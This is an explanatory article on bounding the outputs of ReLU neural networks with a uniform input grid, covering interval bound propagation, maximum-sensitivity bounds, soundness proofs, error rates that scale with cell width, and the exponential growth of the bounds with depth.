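# Bounding the outputs of ReLU neural networks with a uniform input grid, and why the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs

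## What is a network's output reachable set, and why enclose it?

The output reachable set of a neural network is the set of all outputs the network gives for inputs in a chosen region. Knowing this set, or a somewhat larger set that certainly contains it, can settle questions about infinitely many inputs at once, such as whether an aircraft controller ever advises a turn into traffic or whether a slight change to a photograph can change the label a classifier gives it. Answering such questions is called neural network verification. One of the simplest methods divides the input region into a uniform grid of boxes, bounds the outputs for each box, and takes the union of the bounds.

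Xiang, Tran and Johnson introduced this grid method in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017; journal version 2018). Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline for newer methods and as a component of them. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists the uniform grid as one of several ways to split an input set before bounding the network's outputs on each piece.

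### The network and its reachable set

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function f to every entry of the result:

y = f(Wx + b)

The output y becomes the input of the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases. After training, the whole network is an ordinary function F, so the same input always gives the same output.

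The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when its ReLU outputs a positive number and inactive when it outputs zero. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, and its graph is made of flat facets joined at creases. The only property of ReLU that the grid method needs is that it never decreases as z grows.

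If X is the set of inputs under study, the output reachable set is Y = {F(x) : x in X}. In most of what follows, X is a box, which means each input ranges over its own interval.

A network small enough to work out by hand has two inputs, two outputs and a single layer:

y₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1)
y₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2)

Let each input range from 0 to 1, so that X is a unit square. Before the ReLUs act, the weights and biases map this square to a parallelogram with corners at (−1, 2), (−0.5, 2.5), (2.5, −0.5) and (2, −1). Each end extends past an axis, where one coordinate is negative. The ReLUs replace the negative coordinate with zero, which flattens each end onto an axis. The reachable set is therefore a diagonal strip with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1), plus two line segments, one along each axis from 2 to 2.5. It is not convex, because the straight line between (2.5,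 0) and (0, 2.5) passes outside it.

The exact shape can be found for larger networks too. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) works out the general procedure, in which a polyhedron that enters a ReLU layer comes out as a union of polyhedra, one for each possible pattern of active and inactive neurons. A layer of k neurons has 2^k such patterns, though many of the resulting polyhedra may be empty, and the next layer can split each nonempty polyhedron again. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the exact approach does not scale, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that exact verification is NP-complete.

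So most methods compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains Y but may also contain other points. For the small network, the tightest enclosing box is the square from 0 to 2.5 in both directions. Its area is 6.25, while the strip's is 1.5, so about three quarters of the box is outputs the network never produces. But the box takes very little computation, because it depends only on the smallest and largest value of each output, not on how the two outputs vary together.

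### Why testing does not settle the matter

A safety specification is a set of allowed outputs. All other outputs form the unsafe region, and the network is safe on X if no point of Y lies in that region.

Testing a finite number of inputs can't guarantee that every output is safe, because X contains infinitely many inputs and an untested one could still produce an unsafe output. Suppose that in the small network any output with y₂ above 2.49 is unsafe. The inputs that produce such outputs fill a sliver in one corner of the square, 1/30,000 of its area. Five thousand tests at random points would all miss the sliver about 85 percent of the time.

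Random tests do support a statistical claim. If 5,000 uniformly random inputs all give safe outputs, we can say with 95 percent confidence that unsafe inputs fill less than about 0.06 percent of the region. The small network easily meets that standard and is still unsafe. Whether this is good enough depends on where the inputs come from, since an attacker would search for the bad corner rather than pick points at random.

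Xiang and colleagues faced this problem in their robot-arm example. They trained an MLP to predict the position of the end of a two-jointed arm from its two joint angles, using only angles between 75 and 105 degrees. The specification required the predicted position to stay inside a given rectangle for all angles between 60 and 120 degrees, which included a buffer zone with no training data. They ran 5,000 random simulations and found no unsafe output, but rightly didn't conclude from this that the network was safe. They then proved it was safe using a grid. With a box radius of 0.05 radians, the enclosure still extended outside the rectangle, but with a radius of 0.02 it fit inside. Like simulation, the grid method runs the network at finitely many points, in this case the centres of the boxes. But it also bounds how far the output anywhere in a box can be from the output at its centre,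 so the conclusion holds for every point in the boxes.

Some current tools still use sampling, though not to produce proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the input set and then searches near the most extreme outputs for violations. The output range it finds lies inside the true range, but a proof needs a range that contains the true one. SobolBox's developer therefore describes its "no violation" results as high-confidence but unsound.

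### Safe, unsafe, uncertain

A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property does hold. Over-approximation makes soundness easy to guarantee. If the enclosure contains every output the network can give and doesn't overlap the unsafe region, then no output is unsafe. A loose enclosure that avoids the unsafe region proves this as well as an exact one would.

A network can be safe even if its enclosure overlaps the unsafe region. Suppose the small network is unsafe when both outputs exceed 1.5. The enclosing square extends to 2.5 in both directions, so it includes points in the unsafe region. The network can't produce any of those points, because its two outputs never add up to more than 2.5, and any two outputs above 1.5 add up to more than 3.

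We can instead cut the input square in half at x₁ = 0.5 and enclose each half separately. On the left half y₁ never exceeds 1, and on the right half y₂ never exceeds 1. The two output boxes together form an L that leaves the unsafe corner empty, which proves the network safe. A grid is appealing because it tightens the enclosure without changing the network.

Xiang and colleagues' procedure returns "unsafe", "safe" or "uncertain". It first runs the network at the centre of each box. If an output is unsafe and the centre that produced it lies in X (boxes at the edge of an irregular region can extend outside it), the procedure returns "unsafe" along with that input. Otherwise it builds the full enclosure and returns "safe" if the enclosure doesn't overlap the unsafe region, or "uncertain" if it does.

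An "unsafe" result is a success for the method. It rests on a concrete input that anyone can feed to the network to see the failure, so it doesn't depend on an enclosure. For example, if the small network must keep y₂ below 2.4, the input (0, 1) shows that it is unsafe, because it gives 2.5. "Safe" and "unsafe" are both facts about the network, while "uncertain" means that the enclosure was too loose to tell which is true. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's scoring follows the same logic, with 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong result.

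Authors use different terms for verification results, which can mislead readers. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, a solver may return "violated" merely because its over-approximation leaves the allowed set, even when the true outputs stay inside. They still call such a solver sound, because their definition of soundness concerns only the claim that a property holds. The solver is not complete, however, because a complete solver never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that isn't there. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the same situation as a false alarm with a spurious counterexample. Running the network on the alleged counterexample reveals the mistake, so Xiang and colleagues' practice of reserving "unsafe" for an actual bad output seems better.

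Smaller boxes can often resolve an uncertain verdict. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, the verdict for a network with two inputs was uncertain with 15 boxes of radius 0.1 and safe with 60 boxes of radius 0.05. But a given refinement may not be enough. When the true outputs come very close to the unsafe region, only a very tight enclosure will avoid overlapping it. If they come right up to its edge, any slack on that side leaves the verdict uncertain.

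These proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Ladner and colleagues point out that an output extremely close to the boundary can land on either side of it depending on such numerical details. Rounding hardly matters for outputs well away from the boundary, and some tools account for it explicitly.

### Who needs the guarantee

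Much of the demand for these enclosures comes from control engineering, where a network takes a few measurements as input and its output determines a machine's next action. Everett lists autonomous vehicles, passenger aircraft and surgical robots among the systems that need safety guarantees, along with robots that explore oceans or other planets, where an expensive experiment can be tried only once.

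The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs that describe the position and motion of the aircraft and a nearby intruder. The networks advise the aircraft to carry on or turn. Katz and colleagues proved that the system always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Both properties can be checked using reachable sets. For the first, the input region is all situations in which the intruder is at least the specified distance away, and the unsafe region is every output that gives any other advice.

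The same kind of question arises for image classifiers, but with very different numbers. Suppose every pixel value in an image can move up or down by at most some small amount r. The altered images form a box centred on the original, with sides of length 2r. The classifier scores each label and picks the highest, so the specification is that the right label's score stays above all the others throughout the box. If that holds, no perturbation of that size can make the classifier mislabel that image. Every other image has its own box and needs its own proof.

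In the 2026 competition, the control benchmarks had between two and six varying inputs. One of them, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark, had five. The image classifiers had between 784, for small greyscale pictures, and about 150,000. A network's size is a poor guide to how many of its inputs vary. One benchmark consists of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary. With the same number of divisions per input, a grid for these generators has as many boxes as one for the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each.

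## How does the uniform grid method work, step by step?

The grid method takes a network, an input set X and a number of segments for each input. It has five steps:

1. Find the smallest and largest value each input takes in X. These ranges form a box that encloses X.
2. Cut the range of input i into M_i equal segments. Each way of choosing one segment per input gives a cell, so there are M₁ × M₂ × … × M_n cells.
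3. Drop every cell that doesn't overlap X.
4. For each remaining cell, compute a box that contains every output the network gives on that cell.
5. Return the union of these output boxes.

The method does not use the network until step 4. In *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, Everett, Habibi and How (2020) call the part that splits the input set a partitioner and the part that bounds the outputs on each piece a propagator. The uniform grid can work with any propagator. The grid method's inventors published two, and most of the detail below explains how they work and differ.

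### Cutting the input set into cells

If input i runs from a_i to b_i, the cuts fall at a_i + m(b_i − a_i)/M_i, for m = 0, 1, …, M_i. *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2018) uses this construction, and its cells can be longer in one direction than in another. The original version by Xiang and colleagues uses cubes because it applies the same radius δ to every input. If the inputs have different units, we can rescale them first and adjust the first layer's weights to match.

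Dropping cells saves work only when X is not itself a box. Suppose X is the triangle of points in the unit square with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and each input has 10 segments. The method drops the 36 of the 100 cells that lie entirely beyond the diagonal and keeps the other 64, including those that extend outside the triangle. If it is hard to tell whether a cell overlaps X, we should keep it, because an unnecessary cell can only make the result looser, while wrongly dropping one could make us miss an unsafe output.

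### Why the union contains every output

To prove that the union contains the whole output reachable set, let x be any input in X. The cells fill the enclosing box, so x lies in at least one of them, say P. Both P and X contain x, so they overlap, and step 3 keeps P. Step 4 gives a box that contains the network's output for every input in P, including x, so F(x) lies in the union.

Soundness depends only on step 4, not on the size or number of cells, so a grid with one cell is as sound as a grid with a million.

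Floating-point rounding can make the computed bounds unsound, and *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* notes that few verifiers that claim to be sound deal with it rigorously. One remedy is outward rounding, in which the computer rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, computed their bounds in ordinary double precision and then rechecked most of them this way. Neighbouring grid cells should also share one stored cut point, because separately rounded edges could leave a tiny gap between them.

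### Maximum sensitivity: one radius for the whole layer

The maximum sensitivity of a network at an input c is the largest change in any output when no coordinate of c changes by more than δ. If we knew it for the centre c of a cell, we could run the network once at c and extend each output by that amount in both directions to get a box containing every output on the cell.

Xiang and colleagues compute such a number one layer at a time. Suppose a layer's inputs all lie within r of a known centre c. Each neuron has weights w_j, a bias b and an activation function f. The computation goes as follows:

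1. Find the neuron's value before activation at the centre, s = Σ w_j c_j + b, and the largest and smallest values it can take when each input moves by up to r.
2. Apply f to all three, and record the larger of the two gaps, f(s_max) − f(s) and f(s) − f(s_min).
3. Take the largest gap over all neurons in the layer as the new radius, and the vector of values f(s) as the new centre. Pass both to the next layer.

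In the first layer, c is the centre of the cell and r is δ. After the last layer, the output box is the final centre plus or minus the final radius.

Xiang and colleagues write step 1 as a pair of convex optimisation problems for every neuron and suggest standard solvers for them, though they add that the solutions can be worked out in advance. They can, and the answer is short. Moving input j by d_j changes the neuron's value by w_j d_j. Since d_j lies between −r and r, the change is at most |w_j| r, and it reaches that maximum when d_j has size r and the same sign as w_j. The inputs move independently, so all of them can do this at once:

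s_max = s + r Σ |w_j|
s_min = s − r Σ |w_j|

So the method needs no solver. The same formula appears in recent work on training verifiable networks. For example, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses it to bound the first layer.

Step 2 is also simpler for ReLU. The graph of ReLU bends upward, so moving up from s changes the output at least as much as moving down by the same distance. So the gap is always ReLU(s_max) − ReLU(s), and we don't need the lower value.

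### Interval bound propagation: two bounds for each neuron

Interval bound propagation drops the centre and the shared radius. It gives every neuron its own lower and upper bound. Suppose input j of a layer lies between l_j and u_j. To get the lowest possible value of a neuron before activation, take l_j wherever the weight w_j is positive and u_j wherever it is negative:

z_low = b + Σ (w_j l_j over positive weights) + Σ (w_j u_j over negative weights)

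Swapping l_j and u_j gives the highest value, z_high. The neuron's output then lies between f(z_low) and f(z_high), and the intervals from all the neurons in a layer are the inputs to the next layer.

The sign rule works because each term w_j v_j is smallest at one end of the interval for v_j, and the sign of w_j determines which end. In a box the inputs vary independently, so every term can be at its smallest at the same time. Applying f keeps the order because f never decreases, so for a single layer the two bounds are the exact minimum and maximum of each neuron's output. Across several layers the bounds stay valid because each layer's box contains all the vectors that can reach the next layer, but they are usually not exact.

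The rule has an equivalent form that suits matrix software. If μ is the vector of midpoints of the input intervals, ρ is the vector of their half-widths, and |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value, then the layer's values before activation lie between Wμ + b − |W|ρ and Wμ + b + |W|ρ. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) uses this form to bound networks inside a control model. The form resembles the formula for maximum sensitivity, but each neuron's interval has its own half-width, and the method recomputes the midpoints after every activation.

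The sign rule above adds each neuron's bias once. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) states the optimisation problems correctly, but its explicit solution mistakenly adds the bias inside every term of the sum, so a neuron with n inputs gets its bias n times. Code that implements this formula can produce wrong bounds. For the neuron y₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1) on the unit square, it would give an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 2.5.

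According to Xie and Alanwar, interval bounds are also the basis of most certified training, in which a developer trains a network so that its safety is easier to prove.

### One cell by hand

The small network from the previous section has two neurons:

y₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1)
y₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2)

We add an output layer that computes s = y₁ + y₂, with no activation function. We divide each input's range from 0 to 1 into five segments, so each cell is 0.2 wide, and take the cell where x₁ runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. Its centre is (0.3, 0.5) and its radius δ is 0.1.

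The method first computes interval bounds. Both weights of y₁ are positive, so its lowest value before activation is 3(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) − 1 = −0.2, using the lower ends of both inputs, and its highest is 3(0.4) + 0.5(0.6) − 1 = 0.5, using the upper ends. ReLU turns −0.2 into 0, so y₁ lies between 0 and 0.5. In y₂ the weight on x₁ is negative, so the lowest value is −3(0.4) + 0.5(0.4) + 2 = 1.0, using the upper end of x₁, and the highest is −3(0.2) + 0.5(0.6) + 2 = 1.7, using the lower end. Adding the intervals for y₁ and y₂ gives bounds of 1.0 and 2.2 for s.

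To compute the maximum sensitivity, we first run the network at the centre of the box. The two neurons give 0.15 and 1.35, so s = 1.5. Each neuron's absolute weights add up to 3.5, so its value before activation can move by up to 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. After activation, the largest possible change from the centre value is still 0.35 for both neurons, so the new radius is 0.35. The output layer has two weights of 1, so the final radius is 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, and s lies between 0.8 and 2.2.

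We can work out the true range here because s is the larger of x₂ + 1 and −3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2. On this cell, s runs only from 1.4 to 1.7.

| | y₁ | y₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 0.5 | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Interval bounds | 0 to 0.5 | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Single radius | −0.2 to 0.5 | 1.0 to 1.7 | 0.8 to 2.2 |

Interval bounds are exact for y₁ and y₂, but the interval for s is four times as wide as its true range. The bound of 2.2 can be reached only if y₁ and y₂ are at their maximums together, but y₁ is largest when x₁ is 0.4 and y₂ is largest when x₁ is 0.2. The interval calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x₁. The extra 0.9 is the cell's excess width, which smaller cells have to reduce.

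The example also shows that the first method can overestimate the maximum sensitivity. The output is 1.5 at the centre and can fall to 1.4 or rise to 1.7, so the maximum sensitivity is 0.2, but the layer-by-layer computation gives 0.7. Xiang and colleagues present the two as equal, which is correct for one layer, but with more layers the computed number is generally only an upper bound. This doesn't affect their safety proofs, because a radius that is too large still covers every output.

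### Why the single radius is looser

Interval bounds are never looser than single-radius bounds. Both methods start from the same cube. If the interval box lies inside the single-radius cube at one layer, then each neuron's range over the box lies inside its range over the cube, which lies inside the next layer's cube. By induction, the interval box lies inside the cube at every layer.

The difference can be large. Take one input x whose cell has radius δ and contains only positive numbers. Let the hidden neurons be z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(10x), and let the output be z₁ + 0.1z₂, which equals 2x on this cell. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ have half-widths δ and 10δ, so the output's interval has half-width δ + 0.1(10δ) = 2δ, which is exact. The single-radius method applies the larger radius, 10δ, to both neurons and gets 10δ + 0.1(10δ) = 11δ. If we replace 10 with a larger number K, and 0.1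 with 1/K, the interval result is still 2δ but the single-radius result is (K + 1)δ, which grows without limit as K increases.

In that example, the loss comes from sharing one radius between neurons with very different ranges. In the hand-worked cell, both neurons had the same radius, and the loss came from centring the box on the network's output at the middle of the cell. At that point, y₁ was 0.15, so a radius of 0.35 extended the box down to −0.2, although a ReLU can't output a negative number.

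Liu and colleagues describe a compromise that gives each neuron its own radius but keeps the box centred. It gets 2δ in the example with K = 10 but still gives 0.8 to 2.2 on the hand-worked cell. They point out that a single radius needs less memory, but their own code stores full boxes anyway, so a single radius would save little there. The code is public, in a software library from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL). Its solver, MaxSens, has one setting for the grid resolution and another, "tight", that selects interval bounds. In the library's own example "tight" is off, so a user who wants the better bounds should check the setting.

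Using a single radius can also loosen some of the bounds when a cell is split. Let x run from −1 to 1, with neurons p = ReLU(0.2x + 0.2) and q = ReLU(2x − 1). On the whole range the radius is 1, which comes from q, and p is 0.2 at the centre, so the upper bound on p is 1.2. Now split the range at 0. On the right half the radius is still 1, but p is 0.3 at the new centre, so its upper bound rises to 1.3, even though its true maximum is 0.4. The effect fades as the cells get smaller, because the radius eventually shrinks with them.

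With interval bounds, cutting every cell in half can never enlarge the union of the output bounds. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) shows that interval bounds are inclusion monotonic, which means that the bounds for a smaller box always lie inside the bounds for any larger box that contains it.

Overall, interval bounds are the better default. The single-radius method has one practical advantage, since it already computes the network's output at the centre of each cell. The verification procedure checks these outputs for real violations, and interval bounds require a separate run to get them.

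### Which activation functions qualify

Both methods apply the activation function to the two ends of an interval and use the results as bounds on the function's output over the whole interval. This works for any function that never decreases, including ReLU, its variant leaky ReLU, and the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid.

The early demonstrations, in Xiang and colleagues' maximum-sensitivity and interval-bound papers, all used networks with a tanh hidden layer and a linear output layer rather than ReLU networks. Xiang and Johnson explain that controllers for complex systems often used tanh, sigmoid or Gaussian functions, while most verification tools of the time handled only ReLU. The proofs also apply to ReLU networks without any change.

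GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, aren't monotonic. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) falls as z rises to about −1.28, where it reaches its minimum of about −0.28, and increases from there. On the interval from −3 to 0, its values at the ends are about −0.14 and 0. Using those as bounds would miss the lower values in between, so the enclosure would not be sound.

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, gives a rule for bounding SiLU, GELU and similar non-monotonic functions over an interval. If the interval contains the point where the function is lowest, the lower bound is the function's value there. Otherwise it is the smaller of the two end values. For SiLU, the upper bound is always the larger end value. On the interval from −3 to 0, the rule gives the correct SiLU bounds of −0.28 and 0. Xiang and Johnson work out a similar rule for the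 Gaussian e^(−z²), whose upper bound is 1 whenever the interval contains 0. The extra check adds very little computation per neuron. Only the simple endpoint formula is limited to monotonic activations, although *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* attributes that limit to interval bound propagation itself.

### What a cell costs, and what to store

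The computation needed to bound one cell is proportional to the number of weights in the network. Interval bounds use every weight twice, once for the lower bound and once for the upper, which is about as much work as running the network on two ordinary inputs. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) estimates the work at four network evaluations, because it splits each weight matrix into a positive and a negative part and multiplies both parts by both sets of bounds. Half of those multiplications involve zeros, and the midpoint form avoids them.

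Using the single radius can reduce computation further, because the sums Σ |w_j| are the same for every cell and a program can compute them once for the whole grid. After that, each cell needs one ordinary run of the network plus a few operations per neuron.

For an ACAS Xu network, with about 13,000 parameters, interval bounds take roughly 26,000 multiplications per cell, which is trivial for a modern computer. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of boxes stays the same from layer to layer, unlike the number of polyhedra in the exact method. No cell depends on another, so a program can process the cells in parallel.

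The published timings grow roughly in proportion to the number of cells. In the interval-bound paper, a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons took 0.14 seconds for 900 cells, 0.25 seconds for 1,600 and 0.38 seconds for 2,500, or 0.15 to 0.16 milliseconds per cell. The network has only 20 weights, so nearly all of that time must be software overhead. The maximum-sensitivity method also took 0.25 seconds for 1,600 cells on Xiang and colleagues' network of the same size. Xiang and Johnson report the same interval timings, to the microsecond, for a network with seven hidden neurons, so their table probably isn't an independent measurement.

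So each cell takes little computation, and the total running time depends mainly on the number of cells. Memory can also become a problem, but often the program doesn't need to store the output boxes. To check a safety specification, it can compare each box with the unsafe region as soon as the box is computed, then discard it. It has to keep the boxes only if someone needs their union, for example to plot it, check it against a specification written later, or pass its exact shape to another computation.

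If only the range of each output matters, the program can keep a running minimum and maximum for each output instead of storing every output box. For the robot arm, Xiang and colleagues (2020) used a uniform grid of 16,384 cells. Storing every output box takes 65,536 numbers, while storing the outer rectangle that encloses them takes four. This rectangle runs from −12.03 to 1.12 in one direction and from 2.84 to 14.89 in the other. The allowed region is also a rectangle, from −14 to 3 and from 1 to 17, so the outer bounds are enough to prove safety. Whenever the allowed region is a box, the outer bounds fit inside it exactly when all the individual boxes do, so the safety check doesn't need the individual boxes.

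For other shapes, using only the outer bounds can make the safety proof fail. The L-shaped union in the previous section proved the small network safe, but its outer bounds form a square that includes the unsafe corner.

Some applications need even less than the outer bounds. Everett and colleagues studied a collision-avoidance network that scores 11 possible actions when the position of another vehicle is uncertain. The controller compares the actions by their worst-case scores, so it needs only the lower bound of each output.

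## How fast does the error shrink as the boxes get smaller?

The error shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the boxes. For every network, we can compute a number γ from the weights such that the output interval for a box of width h is at most γh wider than the true range. Some networks have an error of exactly γh in every box, so interval bounds can't guarantee a faster rate.

### Why interval bounds are too wide

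Interval arithmetic lets every quantity take any value in its range, regardless of the others. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. Then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the interval from itself gives −1 to 1, because the calculation allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1. Interval analysts call this the dependency problem. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three variables between −1 and 1. Adding 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z leaves 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3, but interval arithmetic gives −5 to 9.

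The same thing happens in a neural network when a layer sums the outputs of neurons that depend on the same inputs. This effect caused the 0.9 of extra width in the cell worked by hand.

Without activation functions, we can write down exactly how much precision interval bounds lose. Two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ then compute W₂W₁x, apart from the biases. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that the true half-widths of the outputs are |W₂W₁| times those of the inputs, while interval bounds give |W₂||W₁| times. The interval bounds can be wider because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents positive and negative contributions from the same input from cancelling.

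The two agree only if no two routes through the hidden neurons from the same input to the same output contribute with opposite signs. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, but few others do. For a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights to meet it, a designer could freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix, and those would determine the other 81.

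### Excess width is at most γ times cell width

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, define excess width as the width of the computed output interval minus the width of the true output range. They bound it using one number per layer. In the form we need here, that number is the infinity norm of the weight matrix, ‖W‖∞, which is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights in any row.

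Suppose a network has L layers, and the slope of the activation function in layer k is never more than ξ_k. For ReLU, ξ_k is 1, and it is also 1 for an output layer with no activation function. Let

γ = ξ₁‖W₁‖∞ × ξ₂‖W₂‖∞ × … × ξ_L‖W_L‖∞

The theorem states that if no side of a cell is longer than h, the excess width of every output is at most γh.

The proof follows the half-widths of the intervals through the network:

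1. Let ρ be the vector of half-widths entering a layer. Before activation, the half-widths are exactly |W|ρ.
2. Each entry of |W|ρ is a sum of terms |w_j|ρ_j. It is at most the row's total Σ|w_j| times the largest entry of ρ, and so at most ‖W‖∞ times that entry.
3. An activation function with slope at most ξ can stretch an interval by a factor of at most ξ. So the layer multiplies the largest half-width by at most ξ‖W‖∞.
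4. The largest half-width starts at h/2 or less. After L layers it is at most γh/2, so every output interval is at most γh wide. The true range can't have negative width, so the excess is at most γh too.

The same argument covers the single-radius method, because each layer multiplies the shared radius by at most ξ‖W‖∞. In the cell worked by hand, the layers have norms 3.5 and 2, so γ is 7. The cell is 0.2 wide, so the limit is 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The single-radius interval is exactly 1.4 wide, and the interval bounds are 1.2 wide with an excess of 0.9.

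The proof also shows that, as h shrinks, the union of the output boxes converges to the reachable set itself, including any dents and corners, and not just to its outer bounds. Each cell's output box is at most γh wide in every direction and contains at least one true output, so every point in the box is within γh of a true output in each coordinate. The same is true of every point in the union of the boxes for the cells the grid keeps. If a network's outputs all stay some positive distance away from the unsafe region, a fine enough grid will therefore prove the network safe.

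### Which norm, and whose theorem

Xiang and colleagues don't say which norm ‖W‖ means in this theorem, either in 2018 or when they restate it in their 2020 paper on control systems. The infinity norm is the one that matches their definition of a box's width as the length of its longest side. A reader might instead use the spectral norm, MATLAB's default, which measures how much a matrix can stretch the ordinary length of a vector. The resulting limit can be too small, as the example network below shows.

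Their proof also has a gap. They first show that γ limits how fast the network's true output can change. They then apply the same constant to the interval bounds, using a lemma they credit to a textbook by Moore, Kearfott and Cloud. The lemma is false as they state it. For example, the function x − x never changes, so its constant is 0, but interval arithmetic gives it an interval of width 2h on a cell of width h. The theorem is still true, because the direct proof above doesn't use the lemma.

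Ramon Moore developed the underlying idea in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, long before it was used on neural networks. He showed that for a broad class of functions, cutting the input range into M equal parts makes the excess width shrink at least as fast as 1/M. *Interval analysis* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) surveys other uses of the same arithmetic, such as enclosing the solutions of systems of equations. *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains a computer-checked proof that splitting converges for functions of this kind.

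### A network that reaches the limit

A very small network shows that the theorem can't be improved in general. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and computes

F(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Both neurons are active throughout, so the output is (x + 1) − x = 1 for every input. Now take a cell from a to a + h. The first neuron lies between a + 1 and a + 1 + h, and the second between a and a + h. Subtracting the intervals gives

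[1 − h, 1 + h]

The true range is a single point, so the excess width is 2h. The first layer has norm 1 because each neuron has one weight of 1. The output layer has norm 2 because its weights are 1 and −1. So γ = 2, and the excess width is exactly γh.

Every cell gives the same interval, so the union over the whole grid is also [1 − h, 1 + h]. The error is inversely proportional to the number of segments. With 10 segments the grid encloses the output between 0.9 and 1.1, and with 100 segments between 0.99 and 1.01.

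The network extends to any number of inputs by averaging:

F(x) = (1/n) Σ [ReLU(x_i + 1) − ReLU(x_i)]

There are now 2n hidden neurons, each with a single weight of 1, so the first norm is still 1. The output layer has 2n weights of size 1/n, which add up to 2, so γ is 2 for every n. On a cube of side h, each bracket gives [1 − h, 1 + h], and so does their average. The error per cell therefore depends only on h, although the number of cells of that width also depends on the number of inputs.

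The averaged network also shows why the spectral norm fails. The spectral norms of its two layers are √2 and √(2/n), and their product is 2/√n. With four inputs, this product would limit the excess width to h, but the actual excess width is 2h.

Other interval methods can converge faster. Centred forms take the function's value at the middle of the cell and add a bound on how far the function can move from that value within the cell. For smooth functions, their excess width can fall in proportion to h², so halving the cell width divides it by four. *Theoretical rate of convergence for interval inclusion functions* compares centred forms with plain interval arithmetic for use in global optimisation. A ReLU network isn't smooth at its creases, but it is linear between them, and a method that records how each neuron depends on the input would cancel the x terms in x + 1 − x and get exactly 1.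 Linear relaxation uses this idea. Plain interval propagation discards that information at every layer, however small the cells are.

### Depth makes γ grow exponentially

γ is a product with one factor per layer, so it grows exponentially with depth if the factors stay above 1. The actual interval bounds can grow just as fast, even when the network does almost nothing.

If a layer rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the next layer rotates by another 45 degrees, interval propagation rotates the box instead of the square, so the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight layers, the square is back where it started, but the interval box is 16 times as wide as the square. ReLUs make no difference if the biases are large enough to keep every neuron active. Krukowski and colleagues call this the wrapping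 effect, a term from the study of differential equations, where enclosing a moving set in a new box at each time step causes the same growth.

They also analyze random rotations in higher dimensions, which they regard as a natural starting point for training deep networks. With m neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the interval width by about √(2m/π). With 100 neurons, this factor is about 8, so after five layers the intervals are about 32,000 times as wide as the input box. The smallest box that contains the true outputs is only about 8 times as wide as the input box, because five rotations in a row are equivalent to one rotation.

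Mao and colleagues measure the same loss by tightness, the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the interval box. A tightness of 1 means interval bounds are exact. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 neurons between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. Making all the weights smaller doesn't increase tightness, because both boxes shrink by the same factor.

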